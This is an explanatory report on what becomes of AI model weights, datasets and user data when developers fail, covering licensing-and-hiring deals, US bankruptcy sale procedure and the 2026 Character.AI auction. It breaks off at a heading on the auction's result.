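# What happens to model weights and intellectual property when AI developers fail

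## What an AI developer owns, and how it can come to an end

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence system learns during training. The developer stores them as files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. AI developers fail in the same ways as other companies, by running out of money, losing their staff to a larger rival, or never finding enough paying customers. The weights outlast the company, and may go to a buyer, stay with what remains of the old firm, appear online for anyone to download, or sit on a disk until somebody erases it.

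Creditors care which of these happens, because the model may be worth more than anything else the company has left. The outcome also matters for AI safety, because the next owner might not guard the model's files against theft or limit what customers can do with the model, even if the developer did.

### What a developer holds

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how fully a developer has published a model, divides a model into 17 components, which a failing developer could also use as a list of what it has to sell. They include the final weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights from earlier in training), the training code, the code that runs the model for users (inference code), the training datasets and the programs that prepared them, test results, and documentation. A checkpoint may predate the stage that trained the model to refuse dangerous requests,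 so a buyer who takes everything could receive a less restrained version than the public ever used.

A developer also accumulates assets by running its business, including user accounts and stored conversations. *The New Distressed Asset* (2026), a guide to AI bankruptcies by the law firm Spencer Fane, adds the company's internal records: staff chat archives, code repositories that document how engineers reached their decisions, and people's ratings of a model's answers during development. Companies that train new models want this material because humans wrote it, and Spencer Fane says specialised funds now look for it in failed firms.

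Know-how is harder to sell, since much of it is in the heads of employees who can resign. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, an alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, warns that a model's value may collapse if key engineers leave.

A developer also has contracts. It typically rents chips from a cloud company and licenses data from publishers, and it may license a model from another developer. It also grants licences to business partners and ordinary users. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) adds hybrid agreements that combine intellectual property rights with hosted services and access to data. Which of all these assets is worth most is uncertain. An article by Spencer Fane ranks internal data first and contracts for servers and computing power a close second, but also suggests that a trained model may be the most valuable single asset.

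Some companies that sell AI products own no model. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, distinguishes a company that has adapted another firm's closed model from one that only sends its customers' requests to a model on the other firm's servers. The company that adapted the model holds some trained files of its own, subject to the licence's limits. The company that only sends requests has just a right of access, so there are no weights to sell if it fails.

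A third group builds on open weights, which another developer has published. Cursor, a maker of programming software, trained its Composer 2.5 on top of Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to the blog of Kilo, a coding-tool company. Character.AI, a chatbot company that went bankrupt in October 2026, had stopped developing its own models after its founders left and relied on open ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. When such a company fails, the base model is already available to everyone, so a sale can spread only what the company added. The danger of a capable model reaching a careless owner is therefore greatest when a developer trained its own model and kept the weights private.

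### Why weights are unusual property

Weights are files, so unlike a factory machine, they can be in more than one place, and copying them costs almost nothing compared with training them. Kilo notes that the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, with about 120 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), fits on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, and that the smaller one runs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Much bigger models are still portable. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up 1.6 terabytes and fit on an external hard drive.

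Several parties can have working copies of a model's weights at the same time, and making another copy doesn't affect the existing ones. A seller can therefore deliver the weights and still keep a copy. The buyer can require the seller to promise deletion and sue if the seller breaks that promise, but it has no sure way to check. Copies may also remain in a cloud company's backups, on an employee's computer, or with a customer who runs the model on its own machines. Exclusive ownership gives the buyer a legal right to stop others from using the model, but the buyer can enforce that right only if it discovers the use. Much of that right rests on trade secret law, which protects information only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

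A transfer of weights is also hard to undo. A court can order their return, as it could with a machine, but whoever returns them may have kept a copy.

To build a business on a copy of the files, the holder also needs suitable hardware, inference code and some technical skill. A company that wants to sell the model openly needs the legal rights as well. These requirements hold back a legitimate buyer far more than a thief or a hostile government, which would use the model without a licence.

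### The possible endings

A failing developer's weights can go seven ways. They differ in who makes the decision and in how many people have a copy afterwards.

| Ending | Who decides | Who has a copy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the whole company | Board and shareholders | The buyer, through the company it now owns |
| Licensing-and-hiring deal | Board, and the staff who choose to move | Usually both the larger firm and the original company |
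| Private asset sale | Board, often with shareholders and secured lenders | The buyer, and the seller unless it deletes its own |
| Court-supervised sale | Management proposes, a bankruptcy judge approves | The winning bidder and anyone whose licence includes the weights |
| Liquidation | A trustee, under the court's supervision | Whoever buys from the trustee, or nobody |
| Open-weight release | Management, while it still controls the files | Anyone who downloads them |
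| Storage or deletion | Management, a trustee, or an authority that orders deletion | The keeper of the archive, or nobody |

When a buyer purchases the whole company, the developer continues under a new owner, with its contracts and debts. In a licensing-and-hiring deal, a larger firm licenses the technology and recruits the key staff. The original developer stays independent, but it may keep its weights and lose the people who understood them best. In a private asset sale, the buyer takes selected property and leaves the corporate shell behind. This is faster than a sale through a court, but no court order protects the buyer from the seller's creditors.

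Control over these decisions can be complicated. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the arrangements at a company that is not in distress. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects a majority of the board, and a special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. An ordinary takeover would therefore probably need the agreement of both the trust and the co-founders.

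In bankruptcy, however, a company can sell substantially all its assets without a shareholder vote, according to the law firm Goodwin's primer *Top 10 Questions About Bankruptcy Sales* (2024). Such a sale would not need the founders' majority. The board that the trust elects would still choose which buyer to propose, unless a bankruptcy trustee took its place. Safeguards in a developer's voting rules may therefore stop applying when they matter most, while safeguards that work through the board last somewhat longer.

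Nobody can take back an open-weight release, because the people who downloaded the files still have them. Publication also destroys most of the weights' value to a later buyer, which gives lenders a reason to oppose it. Once a company is in bankruptcy, its managers owe duties to creditors and could hardly give the model away without the court's permission. Storage is cheap by comparison, though someone has to keep paying for it and guarding the files. Storage and deletion are the only outcomes in which nobody new receives the weights.

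### A US bankruptcy, step by step

Most American companies that file for bankruptcy do so under Chapter 11 or Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code. Under Chapter 11, a company keeps operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Under Chapter 7, it closes and a trustee turns its property into cash.

The case begins when the company files a petition. According to U.S. Courts' guide *Chapter 11*, the company must also give the court lists of its assets, debts and executory contracts (those under which both sides still have substantial duties to perform). Filing triggers an automatic stay, which stops creditors from suing for old debts or seizing property. Almost everything the company owns when it files becomes the estate, from which creditors hope to be paid. The estate has no better rights than the company had, so a model the company only licensed does not become the estate's property.

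In Chapter 11, the existing managers normally stay in charge of the company, which is then called a debtor in possession. They must act in the interest of creditors. An official called the U.S. trustee monitors them and appoints a committee of creditors, ordinarily those with the seven largest unsecured claims. The court can replace the managers with a case trustee for reasons such as fraud or gross mismanagement, but it rarely does.

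Every Chapter 7 case has a trustee. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Welcome to the Jungle*, officials choose the trustee in rotation from a panel of local people, typically lawyers and sometimes accountants. The trustee need not know anything about securing model weights.

A company that wants to sell its assets under Chapter 11 uses section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. Often it has already found a stalking-horse bidder, whose signed offer sets the minimum price. This bidder has spent money on lawyers and may still lose, so the company promises it a break-up fee. Goodwin gives the usual range as 3% to 5% of the price and says that many courts, including Delaware's, allow no more than 3% of the cash price, or $600,000 on a $20 million cash offer. The judge must approve the bidding rules at a first hearing, typically at least 21 days after the company asks for it.

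Rival bidders then inspect the assets, often within 30 to 60 days. They sign confidentiality agreements, and competitors may have to leave the review of sensitive material to their lawyers. To qualify for the auction, a bidder typically supplies a signed purchase agreement, a deposit of 5% to 10%, and proof that it can pay. It also declares that it has not colluded with anyone. Goodwin's representative list of requirements doesn't cover how the buyer will use the assets or how well it will protect them. That omission hardly matters for an office building, but it matters more for a model that someone could misuse. The ordinary procedure screens bidders for money and good faith and leaves everything else to other laws or to an objector.

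Bidders may choose which assets to buy and which contracts to take over. They must cover any missed payments on those contracts, and some licences cannot be transferred without the licensor's consent. At the auction, the company picks the highest or otherwise best offer. A lower cash bid sometimes wins because it is more certain to close or would keep the business running (Troutman Pepper, *What Is a Section 363 Bankruptcy Sale*, 2023). A lender with a claim on the assets can bid the debt it is owed instead of cash, and could end up owning a model it never intended to operate.

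An auction of an AI developer's assets can have more than one winner. In the Character.AI auction, one bidder won the platform and its AI models, and Disney won a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to certain intellectual property, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

Creditors, government agencies and other interested parties can object to the sale in writing before a set deadline, which may pass before the buyer is known. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set the objection deadline six days before bids were due, although parties could still challenge a new winner at the sale hearing.

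At that hearing, the company must show that it chose the best bid and dealt honestly. If the judge agrees, the buyer receives the assets "free and clear" of most earlier claims. The law also protects a buyer who acted in good faith, so an appeal generally cannot undo the sale unless the objector first persuades a court to pause it.

A sale can close within a day or so of court approval, because courts often waive the usual 14-day wait. The whole process often takes 45 to 90 days from filing, according to Troutman Pepper. A fast sale suits assets that lose value quickly, but it leaves regulators little time to find out what a model can do and who wants to buy it. Once the files have changed hands, a successful appeal would come too late to keep them secret.

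### How much evidence there is

Few model developers have been through this process. Morgan Lewis wrote in June 2026 that there had been "virtually no bankruptcy cases of AI assets" to guide the courts. The best-known earlier case, that of the app-building company Builder.ai in 2025, mostly concerned allegations of fraud and exaggerated claims about its AI, so it settled little about weights. Character.AI's case is more informative. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company put its models, training datasets and users' private conversations up for sale or licence. The sale still needed the judge's approval in early December 2026.

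The rest of the evidence varies in quality. Court papers and securities filings are the most reliable, because people who make false statements in them face penalties. Company announcements give terms and dates but describe the deal favorably. Press reports cover private deals that no court reviews, sometimes relying on unnamed sources. Most of the legal analysis comes from law firms that sell advice on the subject, and much of it predicts how judges will apply old rules to weights. Technical experiments can measure how quickly a model falls behind its rivals or test whether its weights reveal training data, but they cannot show what a trustee will do with the files.

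## Acquisitions and licensing-and-hiring deals: what the record shows

Few AI developers have gone through bankruptcy, partly because larger companies made deals with several struggling ones first. According to OODAloop's *Struggling AI startups look for a bailout from big tech* (2024), big technology companies had rescued at least three once-prominent startups by August 2024 through deals that many in the industry considered effectively acquisitions. PYMNTS later counted at least six such deals since early 2024 and noted that the startups often struggled to survive afterward.

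The larger firms in these licensing-and-hiring deals were Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which can afford better security than a startup. The company left behind is a greater worry, because it still owns its models and a non-exclusive licence does not stop it from selling them to someone else later.

### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection started in March 2022. It trained its own language models and ran Pi, a free chatbot designed as a companion and adviser. Pi was about as capable as many of its rivals but failed to build a lasting audience. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft, which had already invested in Inflection and lent it money, announced that it had hired the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Almost all of their colleagues went with them.

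Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated and obtained internal documents from both companies, so this deal is unusually well documented. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), it had five parts:

- Microsoft offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees.
- It bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of the agreement.
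- It paid a further sum for a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claim over the hiring.
- It enlarged Inflection's credit line and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
- It agreed to lend some of its new recruits back to Inflection as technical support for a transitional period.

Inflection needed the technical support because it still owned the models but had lost most of the people who ran them.

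The CMA found that Microsoft's licence covered all of Inflection's intellectual property relevant to developing chatbots and foundation models, the large general-purpose models that chatbots run on. That would include Inflection 2.5, the company's newest model at the time. The published wording doesn't extend to anything Inflection developed afterwards, but this limit probably mattered little to Microsoft because it now employed most of the people who would have done that work. The CMA observed that intellectual property in this field is unlikely to hold its value unless an expert team keeps improving the product.

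The CMA removed the prices from its published decision. Reuters reported a licence fee of roughly $650 million, in a story carried by ThePrint. ITPro's *Microsoft swerves anti-trust probe over Inflection AI 'arrangements'* gives about the same figure for the whole deal, so it is unclear how the money was split between the licence and the waiver.

Inflection kept its models, its products and the right to license them to anyone. Microsoft told the CMA that none of the agreements transferred Pi, its users or their data. Under a new chief executive, Inflection turned towards business customers, offering Inflection 2.5 through an online interface, licensing partnerships and Microsoft's cloud service. An online interface keeps the weights on the provider's servers, but a licensing partnership may give a partner a copy. In August 2024 Inflection limited how many messages free users could send to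 Pi, to reduce the strain on its chips, and let users export their data.

### Amazon and Adept

Adept trained models to carry out tasks in other companies' software. It had raised more than $400 million and was once worth over $1 billion, but it never launched a successful commercial product, according to ThePrint. On 28 June 2024 it announced that its chief executive, David Luan, and several other co-founders were leaving for Amazon. "Close to 66%" of the staff went too, according to a letter to US competition regulators published by Senator Wyden's office.

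Accounts differ on what Amazon's licence from Adept covers. GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept* describes a non-exclusive licence to "some" of Adept's technology. *Amazon Onboards Adept*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists models, datasets and other technology, and the senators' letter also mentions models and datasets. The datasets matter because a company that has the training data as well as the weights can build a successor to a model, not just run and adapt it. Reports on the Inflection, Character.AI and Windsurf licences don't mention datasets, although "intellectual property" and "technology" could include them.

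Amazon and Adept did not disclose the price of their deal. According to Semafor's *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*, Amazon bought no shares and paid nothing directly to Adept's investors. Adept's co-founders didn't want those investors to lose money, so they arranged to repay them out of what Amazon had paid the company. In a bankruptcy, a court supervises the order of payment, and shareholders receive nothing until creditors have been paid in full. A deal made before bankruptcy can repay investors, so they have a strong reason to support one while the company can still pay its debts.

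Adept continued as an independent company with about a third of its staff and planned to build products for businesses. It had already published some of its models, so anyone could use those without a licence. The deal with Amazon let Amazon, as well as Adept, use whatever Adept had kept private.

Amazon soon made a similar deal with Covariant, a robotics startup. It hired Covariant's co-founders and licensed the startup's models to improve Amazon's warehouse robots, again without disclosing the terms, according to *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*.

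### Google and Character.AI

Character.AI had many users but faced heavy costs for training its own models. In August 2024, Google took a non-exclusive licence to the company's "current" language model technology, Reuters reported. Both co-founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google. The deal also gave Character.AI more money to operate.

Far fewer people moved in the Character.AI deal than in the Inflection and Adept deals. About 30 of roughly 130 employees went to Google, all from the research team, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. The rest kept the chatbot service running.

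Reports differ on how much Google paid in its licensing deal with Character.AI. OODAloop reported a licence fee of $2 billion, while The Information's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning* puts the deal at $2.7 billion. Investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price at the last funding round, which had valued the company at $1 billion. If the number of shares had not changed much since then, that implies a value of about $2.5 billion for Character.AI. Google therefore paid roughly what it would have cost to buy the company, but Character.AI continued to exist separately.

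Character.AI kept its models but soon stopped developing new ones. Until then, it had trained its models from scratch, adapted them and run the service itself, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. Dominic Perella, Character.AI's interim chief executive, told the Financial Times that the company had largely given up competing with better-funded developers, as reported in Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal* (the headline figure is in Australian dollars).

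Character.AI still owned its older models after the deal with Google. A bidder called Smirks and Pangs won the company's AI models in the 2026 bankruptcy auction. A licensing-and-hiring deal can therefore be followed by a second transfer, to a buyer that may have little in common with the first.

### Windsurf, split between Google and Cognition

In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, for $3 billion. The deal collapsed in July, partly because Microsoft would have gained access to Windsurf's intellectual property through its existing relationship with OpenAI, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. An acquisition can therefore expose a company's technology to third parties if the buyer has already promised them rights.

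On 11 July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of researchers, but took no shares in the company. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) reported a price of $2.4 billion for the hires and licensing rights. The licence was non-exclusive and covered only selected technology, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin*.

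Three days later Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced that it had bought the rest of Windsurf. It received the product and its users and took Windsurf over as a standalone business, according to Analytics India Magazine. Because Google kept its licence, Cognition could own Windsurf's technology but could not have exclusive rights to all of it. Every company that licenses its models and later looks for a buyer has this problem, which should lower the price the buyer will pay.

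Windsurf is weaker evidence about weights than the other three companies because much of its tool's value came from other developers' models. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had withdrawn its Claude models from the tool after a dispute. When the sale to Cognition was announced, Windsurf's new chief executive, Jeff Wang, said that Windsurf and Anthropic were "friends" again. The buyer of such a business needs its model suppliers to keep providing access, in addition to acquiring its files.

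### Purchases of whole companies

If OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf had gone through, the companies would not have needed to list the licensed technology. The buyer of a whole company controls everything the company owns, including old checkpoints, training data and internal records that neither side thought to mention. The weights can stay on the same servers, under the same contracts, while the buyer decides who may use them and how much to spend on protecting them.

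SpaceX's purchase of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 took this form. Elon Musk already controlled both companies, so Grok changed owners without changing leadership. A distressed developer would more likely be sold to an unrelated buyer.

Licences and acquisitions pose different safety risks. A licence gives a second company use of the model and may create a second copy, but the original developer can still enforce the limits on its own service. If the developer is acquired instead, no extra copy is made, but the new owner can remove all of those limits at once. Which deal is riskier depends mostly on the buyer, and a startup short of money may have little choice of buyer.

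### Licences that predate any distress

A larger company may also hold rights to a developer's models years before the developer gets into difficulty. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. It has since invested billions of dollars, supplied computing power and built OpenAI's models into its own products.

Britain's competition authority, the CMA, examined this partnership in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). According to *Open and shut*, a commentary on the decision by the law firm Macfarlanes, Microsoft then had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with some exceptions. The licence excluded most other companies, but OpenAI kept the right to sell its own products.

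OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power, though less than before. Microsoft had given up some of its exclusivity as a supplier in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it new computing contracts before turning to others. Microsoft remained the only cloud host for the interface that outside software uses to reach OpenAI's models.

Those were the terms in March 2025. In October 2025 the two companies announced a revised agreement under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run until 2032.

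If OpenAI ran short of money, Microsoft could keep using its models without negotiating a rescue. Any other rescuer would have to accept that a large rival already had rights to OpenAI's main asset. The collapse of OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf suggests that such rights can deter the other party to a deal even when neither company is in distress.

### Why a buyer may prefer a licence and the staff

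Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for most of what Inflection owned. It already had a chatbot, Copilot, and didn't want Pi, its users or its trademark. Amazon likewise said it was not interested in owning Adept's business and technology, Semafor reported. But Amazon did want to use some of that technology. Rohit Prasad, who led its work on advanced AI, wrote to employees that the licence would "accelerate our roadmap" for software agents, according to GeekWire.

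The licence also protects the people who move. Engineers who join a competitor still know how their old employer's models work, and the old employer could sue if they used its trade secrets. Microsoft said it took the Inflection licence to remove this risk. By that account, the licence was more a protection against lawsuits than a purchase of software, and Microsoft might never have needed to run Inflection's models.

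Buyers value the staff highly. In its opening offer for parts of the bankrupt Character.AI, Disney budgeted $180 million for employees and $20 million for the company, according to *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* (Rijo, 2026). Disney's licence did not include the finished models.

A licensee also normally leaves debts and lawsuits with the seller, although it may still face lawsuits over its own conduct. Licensing is also faster, because a conventional purchase of a large startup can require the parties to notify competition authorities and wait for approval. OODAloop reported that the 2024 deals avoided the usual process, and regulators soon began to ask whether the deals were meant to do so.

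### Objections from competition authorities

The legal question over Inflection was whether Microsoft had acquired a business or only hired people. UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common control, and an enterprise can be just part of a business's activities. Buying separate inputs, such as equipment or labour, does not count.

The core of the team moved to Microsoft, but Microsoft argued that it had only hired individuals. It said that each employee had chosen individually to resign and accept an offer, that no minimum number had to accept, and that some people stayed or went elsewhere. The CMA replied that the two companies had prepared for the hiring together, since Microsoft made its job offers only after securing the waiver.

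Microsoft also pointed out that Inflection still owned Pi and its models and could continue developing them, while the former employees now worked on Copilot. Microsoft added that Inflection's consumer and business products depended on each other, and that Microsoft had not continued the combined business. The CMA considered it enough that the team had continued part of Inflection's work, the development of AI for consumers. Microsoft had acquired a group with shared projects and working habits, which it could not have assembled by hiring the same number of people who had not worked together. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence.

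This is the stronger argument, because Inflection had to borrow back its former engineers to keep its systems running, so it had lost more than a few employees. But Microsoft was right that Inflection could still decide what happened to its models, and this matters more for the spread of weights than where the engineers work.

Another obstacle was that Inflection earned too little in Britain to meet the revenue test for a merger review, so the CMA relied on a test based on market share. It measured share by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's. Microsoft and OpenAI together had a share above the 25% threshold, and Inflection added between 0 and 5 percentage points. Microsoft objected that employees have no market share because they don't own a chatbot. The CMA responded by using the share that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had just before the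 team left.

The CMA established that it could review the deal, then cleared it on 4 September 2024. Pi was not putting serious pressure on its rivals, which could easily copy its features, and none of the potential business customers that had looked at Inflection's models found them more attractive than established alternatives.

The same reasoning would apply to most failing developers. A company that is losing money and customers is usually a weak competitor, so an authority that looks only at competition will tend to approve the transfer of its technology. Such an authority doesn't have to consider the danger the model could pose in the wrong hands.

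The review also came late, with a decision nearly six months after Microsoft completed the deal in March. The CMA had extended its deadline by about five weeks because the companies failed to comply with formal demands for information. If the CMA had found a problem, it could have tried to separate the businesses again, but a transfer of know-how and files is hard to undo.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission looked into whether Microsoft had arranged the Inflection deal to avoid disclosing a merger, a source told Reuters in a story carried by ThePrint. In July 2024 the commission also asked Amazon for details about its deal with Adept, according to Reuters' *FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024). The request was informal, and such requests don't necessarily lead to an official investigation. Amazon, Adept and the commission declined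 to comment, though Amazon had said publicly that it did not regard the deal as an acquisition.

Fortune (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that by May 2025 the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI agreement to escape merger review. Under the CMA's reasoning about Inflection, it would be harder to argue that this deal amounted to a merger, because more than three-quarters of Character.AI's staff stayed. But Google hired both founders and paid about as much as the entire company was worth.

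Partnerships without mass hiring have met less resistance. The CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was not a new merger, since Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA found that Google lacked even that much influence over Anthropic, partly because their agreements on computing power and distribution were non-exclusive. A non-exclusive contract therefore helps to keep a partnership outside merger control. Microsoft's non-exclusive contract with Inflection did not keep that deal outside merger control, because Microsoft had also taken the staff.

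### What the companies have kept private

None of the startups was publicly listed, so none had to publish its contracts for investors. The larger companies are listed, but these deals are small relative to their revenue. Microsoft's revenue was about $212 billion in 2023, and the $650 million Inflection fee was about 0.3% of that, so the company had little reason to describe the licence in detail to shareholders.

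Even the CMA's long decision doesn't settle who has which files, because the CMA redacted the list of intellectual property that the licence covers and at least one other right that it grants. The published text shows that Microsoft had permission to use everything relevant to Inflection's models, but it does not establish that Inflection delivered the weights or that Microsoft ever loaded them onto its own machines. If Microsoft wanted the licence mainly to prevent lawsuits, it may not have asked for the files.

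The other deals are described even more vaguely. Google licensed "current" technology from Character.AI and "select" technology from Windsurf, and Amazon licensed "models" from Adept. These terms don't identify specific checkpoints, so outsiders cannot tell whether a licence included earlier, less restrained versions of a model.

The companies have not published any terms on deletion either. A licence could require the larger firm to erase its copies when the agreement ends and protect them to a stated standard until then, or bar it from sharing them with partners. Such clauses are ordinary in contracts over valuable secrets, and some of the licences probably contain them. Regulators that reviewed the deals for their effect on competition had no particular reason to ask about these clauses.

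A bankruptcy makes more information public than a licensing deal does. Google's 2024 licence from Character.AI remains private, but when Character.AI sold its assets in 2026, it directed the public to a website with the court filings.

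## The Character.AI bankruptcy: models, code and chats at auction

Character.AI's app lets people talk to AI characters, including cartoon figures, celebrities and self-described therapists. Its developer, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (*In re Character Technologies*, No. 26-11603). Seven weeks later, it auctioned its models, its brand and its users' accounts. The court filings show how the company chose its buyers and who tried to stop the sale.

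### Why the company ran out of money

Character.AI took in $5.3 million in August 2026, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and roughly $2.5 million from advertising, which it had introduced about a year earlier. It was still making an operating loss of $8 million to $9 million a month. These figures come from a sworn declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams, as reported in Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026). The company's costs were therefore $13 million to $14 million a month. Computing made up 45% of that, or about $6 million, which was more than the company's revenue.

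The app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it. By then Character.AI relied on open models and no longer trained large ones from scratch. Although the weights were free, the service still wasn't cheap to run, because every message needed computing power. Anyone who buys the app to run it will also have to pay for that computing power.

Adams also blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Several families had sued over suicides and self-harm. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia alleged that a chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts before he died. The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026, Jones reports. A year earlier, the company had begun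 restricting open-ended chats for users under 18, and it eventually ended them.

The lawsuits and investigations scared off investors, but they don't fully explain the failure. The company said in its filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). Adams is also a senior managing director at Areté Partners, the company's proposed financial adviser. He had a reason to stress how fast the company was losing money, since he was asking the court for a quick sale, but he gave the figures under oath.

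The company estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. Reuters named no creditors. The company told the court that its list of creditors had more than 200 entries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

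### Disney's opening bid

Character.AI entered bankruptcy with an agreement, signed on 13 October, to sell some of its assets to Disney. Disney offered $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to certain intellectual property and for certain of the company's legal claims, and became the stalking-horse bidder for those assets. A year earlier, it had sent a letter demanding that Character.AI stop using Disney's copyrighted characters.

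The two companies had been working together for some weeks before the filing. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, they signed a transition services agreement on 18 September, with terms on exclusivity and prepayment. Disney had also hired Adams's predecessor as chief executive. In its filing, the company describes that person as an insider, meaning someone so close to a bankrupt company that courts examine its dealings with them more closely.

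Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive and sought a non-exclusive licence, but did not take the app. This resembled the licensing-and-hiring deals that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made with startups. Because Character.AI was bankrupt, rivals could outbid Disney and creditors could object. But a court can supervise only what a company still has when it files, and Disney had already hired the chief executive by then.

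Little is public about the claims Disney would receive. Buyers sometimes acquire a bankrupt company's claims so that nobody brings them against the buyer or its new employees. The proposed order for the Disney sale also covered releases, in which a party gives up its right to sue.

### The terms for everyone else

Disney didn't want the app, so the company had to find another buyer or shut it down. Its original deadline for completing a sale was 17 December.

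The bidding rules drew objections before the auction was scheduled. The U.S. trustee's office, part of the Justice Department, asked for an independent adviser on users' privacy. A coalition of 39 states and the District of Columbia supported the request, partly because the company had not made clear whether it would sell the whole platform, according to Rijo's *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman* (2026). The states filed their own objection to the rules on 23 October. A week later Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections, and he approved the rules on 4 November.

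The next day the company filed a 48-page standard contract for prospective buyers of the assets outside Disney's licence. According to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026), the contract left the price, the deposit and the list of assets blank. The buyer would take everything "as is" and would have little recourse after the sale closed. Investigations by attorneys general would not count as a serious problem on the company's side.

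In October the states had set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data, but the standard contract contained none of them. A judge can still add conditions when approving a sale, but the omission let bidders calculate their offers without allowing for them. Anyone who wanted the conditions would have to get them added at the end of the process, when new obligations might drive away the only willing buyer.

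"As is" terms are common in bankruptcy because the seller will soon have no money to pay damages. Someone who buys a model on these terms must find out what data went into it and how it behaves when someone tries to misuse it. Bids were due on 24 November, 19 days after the company filed the contract, which left little time to test a set of models. A bidder mainly interested in the users, though, might not have wanted to test them.

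### A bidder with an unnamed backer

The company had until 14 November to name an opening bidder for the remaining assets. On that day it chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed the day before. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and would also take over certain debts. The offer covered the AI models, the app, users' chats and the company's accounts with advertising networks, according to Rijo's *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026).

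If another bidder won, Smirks and Pangs would receive a break-up fee of $350,000. That is 3.5% of the cash price, slightly above the 3% that Goodwin gives as the usual limit in Delaware. The percentage is lower if the debts count towards the price. The states asked the judge to refuse the fee and to reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, according to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026).

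Investors routinely set up a company for a single purchase to keep its debts away from their other holdings, so a newly formed buyer isn't suspicious in itself. But because a new company has no record to check, an assessment of the buyer has to look at the people behind it. The states pointed out that the contract named no parent company or investors, according to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026).

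On 19 November Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the identity of Smirks and Pangs' backer confidential. It argued that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy and hurt its ability to compete in AI. The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on 24 November, on condition that the company name the backer, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Its fund, Octave Fund I, owns all of Smirks and Pangs, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

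The U.S. trustee's office and the court's privacy adviser had opposed the choice of bidder. They withdrew their objections once they had the name, Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The disclosure identified the firm that manages the fund, but press reports did not name the fund's investors, who might matter if the assets were more sensitive.

Competing bids were due on the same day as the judge's decision. Until then, a rival could not be sure whom it was bidding against. The public learned the backer's name only a week before the auction.

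### The result of the auction

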